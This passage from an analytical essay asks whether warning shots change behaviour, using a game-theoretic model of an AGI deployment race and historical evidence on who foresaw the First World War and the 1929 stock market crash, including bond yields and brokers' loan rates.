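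Two earlier attacks show how little the public's reaction depends on technical severity. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They caused no physical damage, but the company suspended the pipeline and paid a $4.4 million ransom, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

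A similar attack with AI would therefore probably get attention. It would be harder to turn that attention against AI development, because developers could say that defenders need the same abilities that helped the attacker. If a hostile state carried out the attack during an international crisis, people would be angry with that state and have little time to think about AI. They might demand restraint in AI development only if attacks continued and AI defences visibly failed to stop them.

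A list of eight conditions can make success seem less likely than it is. If an incident had an 80 percent chance of meeting each condition, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight only 17 percent of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). But with ten such incidents, the chance that at least one met them all would be about 84 percent. Both calculations unrealistically assume independence. A shocking attack is likely to be both visceral and sudden, which raises its chance of meeting all eight conditions, but people may barely notice an attack after living through many others. The framework also leaves open the possibility that several partial warnings might together build support for a policy that no single event would have produced.

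### Why a race can blunt the lesson

Companies and governments might understand a warning perfectly and still feel unable to slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each rival D, no matter which of them deployed it. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

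Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A rival decides whether to lead by comparing the payoff from leading with the payoff from not leading. Both include the expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)D, so subtracting one from the other cancels that term and leaves πV − I. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 100, a disaster would cost each side 1,000, and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower expects −200. Both expect to lose, but the leader expects to lose 70 less. If a warning shot then convinces both sides that a disaster would cost 2,000, the expected payoffs fall to −330 and −400, and the difference is still 70.

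A developer with no rival would deploy only for a prize worth more than 262.5, since (10 + 200)/0.8 = 262.5. With a rival, it would deploy for any prize above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because rivals in it deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody deployed. A more harmful disaster widens the region.

The cancellation follows from the assumption that if one side holds back, the other deploys anyway, with the same risk of disaster, so holding back protects nobody. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait.

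The harm from a disaster, D, matters again when the rival's behaviour is uncertain. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if one side holds back, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both sides get nothing. The advantage of leading becomes πV − I − (1 − q)(1 − π)D. Leading is better only if q is above 65 percent with the original numbers, or above 82.5 percent after the warning shot doubles D. A frightening incident could therefore stop two rivals if each thought the other might wait.

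A warning shot might also change developers' estimate of π, the chance of a safe system, and π does not cancel. If their estimate fell from 80 percent to 10 percent, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from 12.5 to 100. Tan assumes that a warning shot mainly makes people think a disaster would be worse, but an accident with a supposedly safe system seems at least as likely to make them doubt its safety.

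Mistrust can have the opposite effect. If a company thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, it has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to a tenth of D. A warning shot that doubled D would double that incentive, speeding up a race between companies that each thought itself more responsible than the other.

Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a 2025 RAND study that fear of disaster can produce restraint. In their model, the rivals are still deciding whether to race, and cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. In Tan's model, the rivals are already racing, and each assumes the other will continue. The models differ mainly in whether a player can still expect its rival to stop.

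Governments could also change the payoffs. If rivals agreed to split the prize equally, neither would gain from being first. A regulator could require a large deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate. Full deterrence would take a deposit of 2D, however, which nobody could pay if D were the ruin of the world. Inspections could reassure each side that the other was years away from AGI, but might make them rush once they showed that the other side was close. Tan accepts that a warning shot would work if it were severe enough to bring about measures like these.

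### What past crises should look like

If the sceptics are right, the records of 1914, 1929 and 2008 should show plenty of worry and little agreement. People who hid their fear to avoid looking foolish should sound more alarmed in private letters and closed meetings than in public. The records should also show that contemporaries read the same events in opposite ways, and that many took comfort from near misses, treating each diplomatic crisis that ended peacefully or each market fall that reversed as proof that the system could cope. Finally, they should show that officials responded to the first serious failures by acting on the wrong problem, often with a measure that someone had already wanted.

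Broad agreement about the right danger would count against this view, as would a first failure that most people understood. Complete surprise among well-informed people would not clearly support it, because the signs might have been absent rather than disputed.

Competition should have made fear less of a restraint on governments than on investors and bankers. A government in July 1914 could fear that its rivals would fight whether or not it held back, which is close to Tan's assumption. But an investor who sold shares in the summer of 1929 escaped the crash, and a bank that stopped buying risky mortgages in 2005 avoided some of its own losses, even if it could not escape the recession. If bankers who expected a collapse carried on anyway, they must have had other reasons, such as the profits they would have given up by stopping too early.

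## Who expected a European war before August 1914

Many people predicted a great European war in the decades before 1914, and a few described it very accurately. Most of those who could have prevented it, or who stood to lose money by it, still thought it unlikely, many of them until the last week of July. Many people were sure that such a war would be ruinous, but some of them concluded from this that no government would be foolish enough to start one.

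### Soldiers who expected a long war

Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke had led the Prussian army to victory over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. In May 1890, aged 89, he told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that the next war might last seven years or even thirty. He said the threat of this war had hung over Germany for more than ten years "like a sword of Damocles", as translated in *A Thirty Years' War* (1993), a lecture to the Royal Historical Society. He argued that the great powers were now so heavily armed that one or two campaigns could not crush any of them, and that a beaten country would recover within a year or so and fight again.

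That week The Spectator's *Two Speeches in the Reichstag* called this by far the most appalling forecast anyone had made about the next war. Members, most of whom had seen a campaign, listened in silence. People had begun to hope that wars between whole nations under arms, however bloody, would at least be short, but the most respected soldier in Europe had just told them otherwise.

Moltke was arguing for a larger army. The government wanted 18,000 extra recruits a year, which under three-year service meant 54,000 more men in barracks. A newspaper report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, repeated the view that his speech had ensured the bill's passage. So the Reichstag noticed the warning, apparently believed it, and acted. It is much harder to say whether enlarging the army made war less likely. Moltke thought that only armed strength kept other countries from attacking,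 and the peace did last another 24 years. But The Spectator pointed out that the preparations also sustained the fear that war must come one day.

The German General Staff accepted that a future war would probably be long and would exhaust the country's men and supplies. Jones and Weinrich explain that it adopted the Schlieffen Plan, a very risky scheme for winning quickly, for this reason. The planners' forecast was sound and they acted on it, but their plan left diplomats less time in a crisis because it depended on starting the war quickly.

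Their successors in 1914 were no more optimistic. In *An Improbable War* (Afflerbach and Stevenson, 2007), a collection of historians' essays on whether the war was inevitable, Günther Kronenbitter wrote about Conrad, the chief of staff in Vienna, and his ally in Berlin, Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth. According to NWWFA's review of the book, Kronenbitter found that both men expected a continental war to damage European civilization for decades and knew that nobody could predict the winner. They prepared for it anyway because they thought duty required it. Neither had the authority to start a war, but their narrow idea of military security put constant strain on the peace.

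In a letter written during the July crisis, Conrad showed the same fatalism, calling the coming fight hopeless. After the war he wrote in his memoirs that it had been inevitable and that no individual could have stopped it. Fried (2007), in *Feldmarschall Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf*, calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It was also a convenient belief for a man who had spent years recommending preventive war. The soldiers, then, believed the warnings of war, but they responded by preparing to fight rather than by trying to prevent it.

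### A Russian forecast of war and revolution

In February 1914 Pyotr Durnovo, a former Russian interior minister, sent Tsar Nicholas II a memorandum against war with Germany (Durnovo, 1914, *Peter Durnovo memorandum to Emperor Nicholas II of Russia*). He thought the rivalry between Britain and Germany must end in war, but argued that neither could defeat the other alone. Germany could not land an army in England, and Britain could seize German colonies and stop German trade without forcing Germany to ask for peace. Britain would therefore fight only alongside stronger land powers, and Germany would bring its own allies, so the war would spread to two blocs.

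Most of the fighting would then fall to Russia, which Durnovo compared to a battering ram. He wrote that Russia lacked ammunition, heavy artillery, machine guns, railways for moving troops, and factories that could make up the shortages. It could not import these things either once the enemy closed the Baltic and the Black Sea. Russians would blame the government for the military disasters that followed. Socialists would promise land to the peasants, the defeated army would be too demoralized to keep order, and the opposition politicians who had stirred up the trouble would be unable to control the people. Durnovo expected the result to be "hopeless anarchy".

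A fuller translation, *A Future Anglo-German War Will Become an Armed Conflict*, includes his forecasts for the smaller countries. The table compares his main predictions with what happened.

| Durnovo's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Russia, France and Britain would fight Germany, Austria-Hungary and Turkey | Correct |
| Italy would not join Germany, and might join the other side if it was winning | Italy joined the other side in 1915 |
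| Romania would wait to see who was winning | Romania stayed neutral until 1916 |
| Bulgaria would side against Serbia | Correct, in 1915 |
| Sweden might join Russia's enemies | Sweden stayed neutral |
| Britain could contribute little on land | Wrong: Britain raised an army of millions |
| France would probably stay on the defensive | Wrong: France attacked in August 1914 |
| Defeat would bring social revolution in Russia and upheaval in Germany | Revolutions broke out in Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918 |

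Durnovo's forecast is so accurate that readers have wondered whether it was written after the events. *The Russian Conservatives in the Era of War and Revolution* (2017) dates its first publication to 1922, when almost everything in it had already happened. An editor's note on the abridged translation mentions these suspicions but reports that the writer Aldanov investigated and judged the memorandum authentic. If it is, *The American Conservative* has good grounds for calling Durnovo probably the most prescient of the pre-war prophets.

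Durnovo also wanted Russia to move away from Britain and towards Germany, because he saw the Russian and German monarchies as the last strongholds of conservatism. His forecast of ruin supported that policy, though this does not make the forecast less accurate. He thought the clash was inevitable only if Russia stayed close to Britain, so he believed the tsar could still avoid it.

Russia did not change sides. The public could not have read the memorandum before 1922, so it could influence only the tsar and his circle, and nothing in Russian policy suggests that it persuaded them about the alliance. But Durnovo was far from alone in thinking Russia unready. Joshua Sanborn's essay in the Afflerbach and Stevenson volume concludes that nobody in the Russian leadership was enthusiastic about war in July 1914, and that the moment seemed to many a very bad one. They believed that part of the warning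 but chose to fight anyway, because they cared more about Russia's standing as a great power.

### Colonel House in Berlin and London

In May 1914 Edward House, President Woodrow Wilson's confidential adviser, travelled to Berlin with a plan to persuade Germany, Britain, France and the United States to limit their armaments. He held no official post, and his title of colonel was honorary. On 29 May he wrote to Wilson that he had found militarism gone "stark mad", and that there would some day be "an awful cataclysm" unless someone acting for the president could bring about a different understanding. He thought no European could do this because there was too much hatred and jealousy. The letter and his diary of the trip appear in *The Intimate Papers of Colonel House*.

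Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built up the German navy, told House that Germany could best keep the peace by frightening its enemies. On 1 June House spoke alone with Kaiser Wilhelm II. The Kaiser said he wanted peace because a few more years of it would make Germany richer, but he would not stop enlarging the navy. House asked why Germany had refused to sign an American treaty that would require a year's delay before any fighting. The Kaiser answered that Germany's strength lay in being ready for war at a second's notice, and that he would not give its enemies time to prepare.

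House waited a week in London before the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was free for lunch. People's minds were on the races at Ascot and on garden parties. When they met on 17 June, House told Grey that some spark might set off a war, and that Germany would then strike at once, without discussion. Grey was visibly impressed. By 26 June, two days before the archduke was assassinated, House could report that British ministers accepted the general idea of frank talks and that he would have lunch with the prime minister the following week.

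House wrote the letter privately, before the war, to a man he had no reason to mislead. But he was describing a danger that only he and Wilson could remove, and he called the trip his Great Adventure, so he had some reason to describe the danger dramatically. He also gave no date beyond "some day", and he focused on the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany, although Michael Epkenhans, another contributor to the 2007 volume, finds that its worst phase had ended by 1914. Britain had won, partly because the German navy had run out of money.

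In January 1914 an American academic who had often visited the Kaiser told House that a general war had been narrowly averted in the Balkans the previous March, but House continued to work on the navies.

By late August Wilson was heartsick, believing that he and House had come close to preventing the war. Years later the exiled Kaiser told a journalist that House's visit had almost prevented it, and Hodgson, in *The Schrippenfest Incident*, knows of no other evidence of what the Kaiser thought of the visit. Both men made these judgments after the war had begun, and nothing in House's June conversations supports them. The Kaiser and Grey had agreed that talks were a good idea, but neither offered a concession. House's warning led to no action because the people who took it seriously saw no reason to hurry.

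### Writers who warned of ruin

August Bebel led the German Social Democrats, a party with millions of voters and no share in government. Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Registereintrag der stenographischen Reichstagsberichte*, an index to the Reichstag's debates, records that he spoke at the party's 1911 congress in Jena about the collapse of economic life at the outbreak of war. Many Social Democrats feared that a war would interrupt the improvement in workers' lives. Bebel was partly right. Credit seized up across Europe within days in 1914, but the German economy went on to support an enormous army for four years.

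Ivan Bloch, a businessman in the Russian Empire, had made a similar argument at much greater length in 1898. He argued in his six-volume *The Future of War* that modern weapons had become so destructive that any attempt at a large war would end in "the bankruptcy of nations". In *Earning from History?*, the historian Ferguson (2008) summarizes Bloch's conclusion as that war essentially had no future. Readers could have taken comfort from that.

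People often cite *The Great Illusion* (1910), by the British journalist Norman Angell, as proof that clever men once thought war impossible. Ferguson writes that Angell considered a war between great powers an economic impossibility, given "the delicate interdependence of international finance". According to *The American Conservative*, Angell argued instead that such a war would be long, costly and futile. Jones and Weinrich also place him among the pessimists.

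Angell is better read as saying that war was futile than that it was impossible. The illusion in his title is the belief that a country can enrich itself by conquest, and he would have had little reason to argue governments out of war if he thought it could not happen. The phrase about finance also fits this reading, because if the banks of rival countries depend on each other, a conqueror who ruins the enemy's banks damages its own. Angell thought countries could not profit from a war, but they could still fight one.

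Other people did say that war between the great powers was over. In the spring of 1914 an international commission reported on atrocities in the Balkan Wars. Its chairman wrote in the introduction that the great powers, unlike the small Balkan states, had discovered that the richest country has the most to lose by war. Henry Noel Brailsford, a British member of the commission and a fierce critic of the arms industry, believed there would be no more wars among the six great powers. These men had just spent months studying what modern war did to whole populations, and they expected everyone else to be as sensible about it as they were.

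Soldiers accepted much of what Bloch and Angell said about the costs of war, but even the younger British and French officers who foresaw heavy losses believed that an attack would still succeed with good training and energetic leaders. The public could also imagine a war. Ferguson mentions popular stories in which Germany conquers England and renames Regent Street "Regentstrasse".

These books were widely noticed, and readers often believed their warnings that a war would be ruinous. But that belief could make readers less likely to expect a war, because they might trust governments to avoid it.

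### What statesmen thought likely

Holger Afflerbach argues in his own essay that European governments thought in much the same way. If they had believed that a great war was unavoidable, they would have expected the murders at Sarajevo to bring it on quickly. Instead the outbreak surprised them. The powers were so heavily armed, and the likely damage was so great, that hardly anyone could imagine a government taking the risk. Afflerbach thinks even the generals who dreamed of a great war could not imagine it. This confidence in the peace made some statesmen less careful than they should have been, which helped bring about the war.

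Other essays in the volume describe how the war also shocked observers in the United States and Japan, where commentators had to look for explanations afterwards. A French schoolbook from before 1914 expressed the common view that "war is not probable, but it is possible."

Friedrich Kießling traces part of this confidence to earlier crises. Between 1905 and 1913 the great powers quarrelled twice over Morocco, once over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, and again during the Balkan Wars, and each time they found a compromise. Kießling suggests that in July 1914 leaders assumed they could find one again.

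This assumption was defensible. Suppose a diplomat in 1905 thought Europe was equally likely to be good at containing crises, with a 2 percent chance of war in each, or bad at it, with a 30 percent chance. He would put the chance of war in the next crisis at 16 percent. Four crises in a row would end peacefully 92 percent of the time if Europe was good at containing them (0.98⁴), but only 24 percent of the time if it was bad (0.7⁴). After four crises without war, he should therefore lean towards thinking Europe was good at containing them, and lower his estimate for the next one to about 8 percent.

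Each crisis changed the people who had to deal with the next, but the calculation treats the crises as independent and equally likely to lead to war. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, war was avoided in 1913 only because Serbia gave way at the last minute. Count Leopold Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, hoped until June 1914 for an agreement with Serbia. After Sarajevo he felt humiliated, knew that people could call his earlier policy weak, and did not intend to look weak again. The Kaiser had learned something different from the Balkan crisis. He told House's academic informant that he had warned Russia he would strike immediately if it attacked Austria, and he took credit for the peace that followed. The same near miss could therefore persuade some leaders that there would always be a compromise and others that threats worked.

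Not all historians accept that the war was improbable. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer revived the argument that Germany was responsible for it. In the same volume as Afflerbach, John Röhl holds that German leaders started it deliberately, and Paul Schroeder argues that the unwritten rules of diplomacy had become so brutal that war was practically unavoidable by 1914. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) puts more weight on a political culture that leaders across Europe shared, and its title compares them to people who walk without seeing where they are going. Clark also warns that the uniforms and court rituals make it easy to see that summer as a costume drama. That view makes it hard to take the participants seriously as people who weighed risks.

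These accounts are mostly about what caused the war rather than whether people expected it, so they conflict with Afflerbach's less than they first seem to. Schroeder could be right that war had become unavoidable even if nobody at the time knew it. War plans do not prove that staffs expected war, since staffs plan for many events they consider unlikely. People who hoped for war did not necessarily foresee this one. The Ottoman leaders, for example, wanted a local war to rescue their position but probably did not predict a general one.

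If a few men in Berlin intended to start a war, as Röhl argues, then they expected it and had reason to hide it, and other people's surprise would be the result of secrecy. Samuel Williamson's essay is some evidence against a long-laid plan, at least in Vienna. He finds that leaders there had not decided on war with Serbia before the Sarajevo assassination and had other priorities. Jones and Weinrich take a position between the two, arguing that no great power wanted the total war that came, but that several governments, especially in Berlin and Vienna, were prepared to risk a general war. Those governments calculated that because everyone dreaded such a war, threatening it would win them concessions.

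On that account, leaders had noticed the arms race and the crises, and they knew how bad a war would be. But most of them did not believe the warning signs, because they discounted the chance that this crisis would end differently from the others.

### Bond prices in June and July 1914

The weekly prices of government bonds are a record of investors' opinions. The safest bond was the British consol, which paid £2.50 a year for ever on each £100 of face value. An investor who bought that £100 of face value for £74 earned a yearly return, or yield, of 2.5/74, which is 3.38 percent. War makes a government borrow heavily, and may lead it to print money or stop paying its debts. When investors who fear this sell their bonds, the price falls and the yield rises, because the next buyer gets the same £2.50 for less money. A rising yield can therefore be a sign that investors fear war.

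Ferguson collected the yields for each Friday of June and July 1914 from *The Economist*. The table shows the yields for six of those nine Fridays, in percent a year.

| Date | Britain | France | Russia | Austria | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 3.38 | 3.49 | 4.13 | 4.71 | 3.90 |
| 26 June | 3.33 | 3.59 | 4.13 | 4.71 | 3.90 |
| 10 July | 3.30 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.65 | 3.92 |
| 17 July | 3.29 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.94 | 3.92 |
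| 24 July | 3.33 | 3.69 | 4.13 | 5.00 | 3.95 |
| 31 July | 3.55 | 3.64 | 4.24 | 5.13 | 4.11 |

The archduke was murdered in Sarajevo on Sunday 28 June. British yields fell slightly over the next three weeks, so investors were paying more for consols than before it. Interest on the safest short-term commercial loans also fell, from 2⅜ to 1⅞ percent in a week. French yields had been rising since mid-June, before the murder, when House found Paris absorbed by a cabinet crisis and a society shooting.

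Austrian bonds were the exception. Their yield rose from 4.65 to 4.94 percent between 10 and 17 July, before Austria delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July. If the bond paid its 4 percent forever, its price fell by almost 6 percent. Some investors had become worried about Austria-Hungary, but the other powers' bonds did not move in the same way, so those investors were probably thinking of a war with Serbia alone.

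The first English-language report that Ferguson could find connecting the Balkan crisis with financial trouble appeared on page 19 of *The Times* on 22 July, more than three weeks after the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. According to the report, strained relations between Austria-Hungary and Serbia had depressed the Stock Exchange, and members had until then been more concerned with the crisis over Home Rule in Ireland.

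After the ultimatum, the market changed fast. The cost of insuring ships rose first, then cautious investors began to sell. Dealers on the London Stock Exchange had borrowed heavily to hold shares, and some became insolvent as prices fell. Foreign customers could not or would not send London the money they owed, which threatened the bill brokers, who traded in commercial debts, and the merchant banks that had guaranteed those debts. The big commercial banks then called in their loans, forcing borrowers to sell at the same time. People queued at the Bank of England to exchange paper money for gold.

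Vienna closed its stock exchange on 27 July, and every other exchange on the continent had closed by 30 July. London and New York closed the next day. London did not reopen until January 1915, and New York did not allow unrestricted trading until April. On 1 August, when *The Times* carried the news that the London exchange had shut, a front-page headline in *The New York Times* still suggested that the Tsar, the Kaiser and the King might arrange peace.

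### From surprise to improbability

Ferguson infers from prices that investors did not expect a war. He then concludes from their surprise that the war did not have a high probability beforehand, because otherwise more people would have seen it coming.

Even a substantial fear of war might have barely moved the price of consols. By the end of 1914 they had lost 9.3 percent, judging from the few sales that took place. If investors in July expected a war to lower the price by about 10 percent, and came to see a 12 percent chance of war, the price should have fallen by only 1.2 percent (0.12 × 10). A fall of that size raised the yield from 3.29 to 3.33 percent between 17 and 24 July, a change that looks tiny in the table. Austrian bonds were more sensitive to the risk of war, since they had lost 23 percent by the end of the year. By the same reasoning, their fall of about 6 percent in the week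 before 17 July would match a new fear of war of about one in four (0.26 × 23 ≈ 6).

These figures are based on the assumption that investors knew roughly how much a war would cost them, but they probably guessed too low. According to Ferguson, financiers were more likely than soldiers to believe that a war would be short. Investors who expected a short war could have thought it fairly likely without selling many bonds.

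Several other things could have kept prices steady. In an earlier article, *Political risk and the international bond market*, Ferguson (2006) asked why political news had moved the London bond market much less between 1881 and 1914 than in the previous four decades. He concluded that the growing separation of national bond markets explained this better than the gold standard, closer links between financial markets or changes in government budgets. If French investors held most of a country's bonds, for example, their fears might barely affect London prices. The Russian yield was 4.13 percent on eight consecutive Fridays, which may mean that few people in London were trading the bond.

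Money was also plentiful. Gold production had grown, banks were lending more for each pound they held in reserve, and savings banks were gathering deposits from people who had never invested before. Much of this money supported bond prices regardless of diplomatic events. The yields of the other great powers' bonds had drifted down since 1880, and the crises over Morocco and the Balkans hardly affected them.

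Ferguson does not think that separated markets can explain why London reacted so slowly in July 1914, and investors' choices support him. Anyone who feared a European war had good reason to buy American shares or stocks of raw materials. Ferguson finds little sign that London investors bought American shares, and no detectable rush into raw materials. Dealers went on holding shares with borrowed money. Almost the only evidence that financiers had thought about a great emergency is a pre-war debate over whether Britain held enough gold. Most investors therefore seem not to have expected the war, though a few weeks of calm consol prices would not have proved this on their own.

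The second step is much weaker. Investors' surprise shows that they did not expect a war, but it is very little evidence of how great the danger was. Ferguson would reply that these investors were some of the best-informed people in the world, and that many of them knew ministers personally. That does make it hard to believe that just any intelligent newspaper reader could have seen the war coming. But Austria-Hungary drew up its ultimatum in secret, with German support, so even investors who knew British ministers did not have the most important evidence of July until the 23rd.

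Ferguson also qualifies his own conclusion. Borrowing from the economist John Maynard Keynes, he says that nobody could assign a probability to a great war. If he is right, a calm market shows only that investors had no way to estimate the probability and carried on as usual, not that war was unlikely.

More recent research suggests that investors were not entirely calm. Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025), in *Canary in a Coal Mine*, asked whether falling bond prices before 1914 reflected fear of coming wars. They conclude that regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans made investors uncertain and led them to start anticipating major wars. They also stress that such wars were hard to foresee and that the effects on the world's financial system were uneven.

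This need not contradict Ferguson. Hanedar and colleagues cover the years leading up to 1914, while Ferguson is most persuasive about the last few weeks before the war. An investor could have demanded slightly higher interest from a troubled government in 1912 and still have failed to see, on 10 July 1914, that the Sarajevo crisis was different from earlier ones. Investors who had begun to anticipate wars also did not necessarily expect one that would involve all the great powers.

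Investors had noticed the earlier conflicts and read about Archduke Franz Ferdinand's murder within a day, but they did not believe a European war was coming until Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. By the time most of them believed it, they were all trying to sell at once.

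## Who expected the stock market crash of 1929

Investors in July 1914 had almost no public warning of a European war, but in 1929 officials and bankers complained about share speculation for most of the year before the market crashed. Many well-placed people thought share prices were too high, and those who lent money against shares took precautions. But most of them expected only a setback, and hardly anyone expected a depression.

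### Warnings in public

On 6 February 1929 the Federal Reserve Board published the objection to speculative lending that it had sent to its regional banks four days earlier. It repeated the statement in full in a letter to the Senate later that month (Federal Reserve Board, 1929). Businesses were already paying between 1 and 1½ percentage points more to borrow, and the Board feared that a further rise would harm trade.

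The Board did not predict a crash. It denied any wish to "set itself up as an arbiter of security speculation or values". When the Senate asked for help with a law against "illegitimate and harmful speculation", the Board replied that the senators' wording differed from that of its own statement, which was about credit.

The statement frightened the market anyway. Time's *Federal Reserve v. Speculation* reported that the Board had scared Wall Street into selling, but judged that it might be too early to declare the bull market over. Officials quickly softened the message. *Speculation in America*, a report in New Zealand's Stratford Evening Post on 9 February 1929, described how some said they hoped for a gradual decline in speculation, apparently to stop prices from falling too fast. The chairman of the House banking committee attacked the Board, and an unnamed "high official" told reporters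 that the Board would go no further.

In March 1929, Paul Warburg, a banker and former vice governor of the Federal Reserve Board, warned that the country was rushing straight towards catastrophe, according to *Times Recalls Mr. Warburg's Warning*, a summary of a newspaper tribute to him by the news agency JTA. The tribute appeared after his death in 1932, when its writer had good reason to pick out a forecast that had come true. Warburg later blamed the disaster on tariffs and other measures that kept prices high while factories produced more and more, so it is hard to tell from the tribute which catastrophe he had in mind.

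Investors discounted both warnings. The Dow, which had ended 1928 at 300, reached 381 on 3 September 1929. Two days later Roger Babson, who made his living from business forecasts, told a conference in Massachusetts that "sooner or later a crash is coming, and it may be terrific." Prices fell at once, in what journalists called the "Babson Break", but soon recovered. According to the journalist Roos, Babson expected a fall of 60 to 80 points. By the close on 24 October the Dow had fallen slightly more than 80 points from its peak, and by 13 November it had fallen 182, to 199.

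Babson had been giving such warnings since the mid-1920s (Financial History, 2026). Figures from Bierman, a finance scholar at Cornell University, put the midpoint of the Dow's range at 151 in 1926 and 178 in 1927. An investor who took Babson's advice and sold at those prices would have avoided the crash, but shares would still have cost more in mid-November 1929 than when he sold them. He would have had to wait for the slump of the following years to buy them back for less.

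Complaints about speculation were common by the autumn of 1929. President Herbert Hoover later wrote that he had asked newspaper editors to warn the country about high share prices. The president of the American Bankers Association said that bankers were "gravely alarmed" by the growth of lending against shares, and several company presidents announced that their companies' shares were too expensive. The economist Irving Fisher's *The Stock Market Crash* (1930) quotes the analyst Emerson Wirt Axe, who wrote on 18 October that "no really sustained advance is to be expected".

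Bierman thinks these attacks on speculation helped to cause the crash. On 3 October American newspapers reported that Philip Snowden, the British chancellor of the exchequer, had called the American market "a perfect orgy of speculation". Prices fell sharply that day, and Bierman suggests the remark may have started the decline. The market faced other problems too, including a rise in British interest rates a week earlier, so nobody can be sure how much Snowden's words mattered.

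Anyone who wanted to disregard the critics could point to excellent business news. The number of companies announcing higher dividends rose from 955 in all of 1928 to 1,436 in the first nine months of 1929. Industrial shares sold for about 15 times annual earnings, which Bierman considers reasonable, although he thinks electricity and gas companies were badly overpriced.

According to *The Great Margin Call* (Borowiecki, Dzieliński and Tepper, 2022), even informed people who thought prices were too high mostly expected them to correct and then keep rising with the economy. The paper counts Babson and the columnist Alexander Dana Noyes as exceptions, and cites research which found that people in 1929 did not expect severe deflation or a deep depression. So the people who thought prices were too high had noticed the danger and partly believed in it, but most expected a much smaller disaster.

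### The price of brokers' loans

People who lent against shares had money at stake, so their terms are better evidence of expectations than most speeches are. An investor who bought shares "on margin" borrowed part of the price from a broker. The broker then borrowed from a bank, or from another lender through a desk at the stock exchange, and handed over the customers' shares as security. In 1926 banks wanted shares worth $125 for every $100 they lent. Most of these brokers' loans were call loans, which the lender could end on any day, but some ran for a fixed term, such as 90 days.

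Rappoport and White (1991), in *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?*, show that interest rates on brokers' loans were normally close to those on other safe short-term loans, but rose well above them in 1928 and 1929. White (2006), in *Anticipating the Stock Market Crash of 1929*, reports that the gap for call loans stayed at about 3 percentage points for a long period. Share prices were no more volatile than before, and lenders were probably asking for more security, which should have made the loans safer. Rappoport and White concluded that lenders feared a collapse that would leave the shares worth less than the debt.

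*Was the Crash of 1929 Expected?*, a 1994 article by the same two economists, estimated how large a collapse the lenders were allowing for by treating a brokers' loan as an option. Suppose a broker borrows $60 against a share worth $100. If the share is still worth more than $60 when the loan ends, the broker repays the loan. If the share has fallen to $50, the broker can default and leave the lender with the share, and the lender loses $10. In effect, the lender has given the broker a right to sell the share for $60, whatever its market price. Traders call this right a put option and say the lender has "written" it.

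If L is the debt and P is the share price when the loan ends, the lender receives:

min(L, P) = L − max(L − P, 0)

The last term is the lender's loss on the option, which the broker pays for through the extra interest on the loan. An option like this is worth more when large price movements are more likely. Rappoport and White could therefore infer from the interest rate and the margin what price movements lenders were allowing for. According to White, the loans implied a possible crash of 25 to 50 percent well before October 1929. The Dow lost 48 percent between 3 September and 13 November.

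White also says that lenders thought a big drop was imminent, which is more than this evidence supports. An extra 3 percentage points a year on a $60 loan brings in 45 cents over three months (60 × 0.03 × 0.25). That would cover a 4.5 percent chance of losing $10 (0.45/10). A lender could charge this much and still think prices would probably hold until the loan ended.

Rappoport and White (1991) used a model to estimate how likely lenders thought a crash was. The model assumes that share prices contained a bubble, an excess over what companies' prospects justified, which grew until it burst. Lenders would lose money only if the bubble burst and the borrower then failed to provide more security. Using quarterly data, they put the chance of both happening at 2.5 percent a quarter. If lenders expected one borrower in twenty to fail in this way once the bubble burst, they must have seen a 50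 percent chance each quarter that it would burst (0.025/0.05). The monthly data imply a chance of about 9 percent a month, or 25 percent a quarter. Either figure would mean that lenders were seriously worried, but the two differ too much to show precisely how worried they were.

*In Search of Stock Market Bubbles* (Liu, Santoni and Stone, 1995) disputed the interpretation of interest rates in this work, which had appeared in a journal in 1993. A similar gap had opened in late 1919 and 1920, when share prices were generally falling, so a wide gap can occur without a boom. Statistical tests also showed no break in the usual relationship between the rates on fixed-term brokers' loans and bankers' acceptances, a form of trade credit. Liu and colleagues also pointed out that the gap disappeared several weeks before 29 October 1929, when frightened lenders should have been charging more than ever.

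White (1995), in *Stock Market Bubbles?*, replied that economists recognize many puzzles in financial markets but disagree about whether investors' fads or better models of companies' prospects will explain them. The episode of 1919 and 1920 is a problem for his view because it suggests that brokers' loans can become expensive for other reasons. The Board's campaign may have been one such reason in 1929, since brokers would have had to compete for the remaining money if banks lent them less.

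### Seats on the stock exchange

Brokers saw their customers' orders, so they may have known more about the market than the public did. To trade on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a broker needed a membership, or "seat", which could be sold. The price of a seat should depend on the profits brokers expect to make there, so White used seat prices to study whether brokers thought the boom would last.

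He first measured how the monthly return on a seat depended on share prices, trading volume and the relative performance of large companies between 1920 and 1927. He then used that relationship to predict returns during the boom, and added up the monthly differences between the actual and predicted returns. By the summer of 1929 these "abnormal" returns totalled about minus 20 percent. In July the model implied a price of $675,000 for a seat, but brokers were paying $575,000. Both prices are adjusted for the new seats the exchange had just created.

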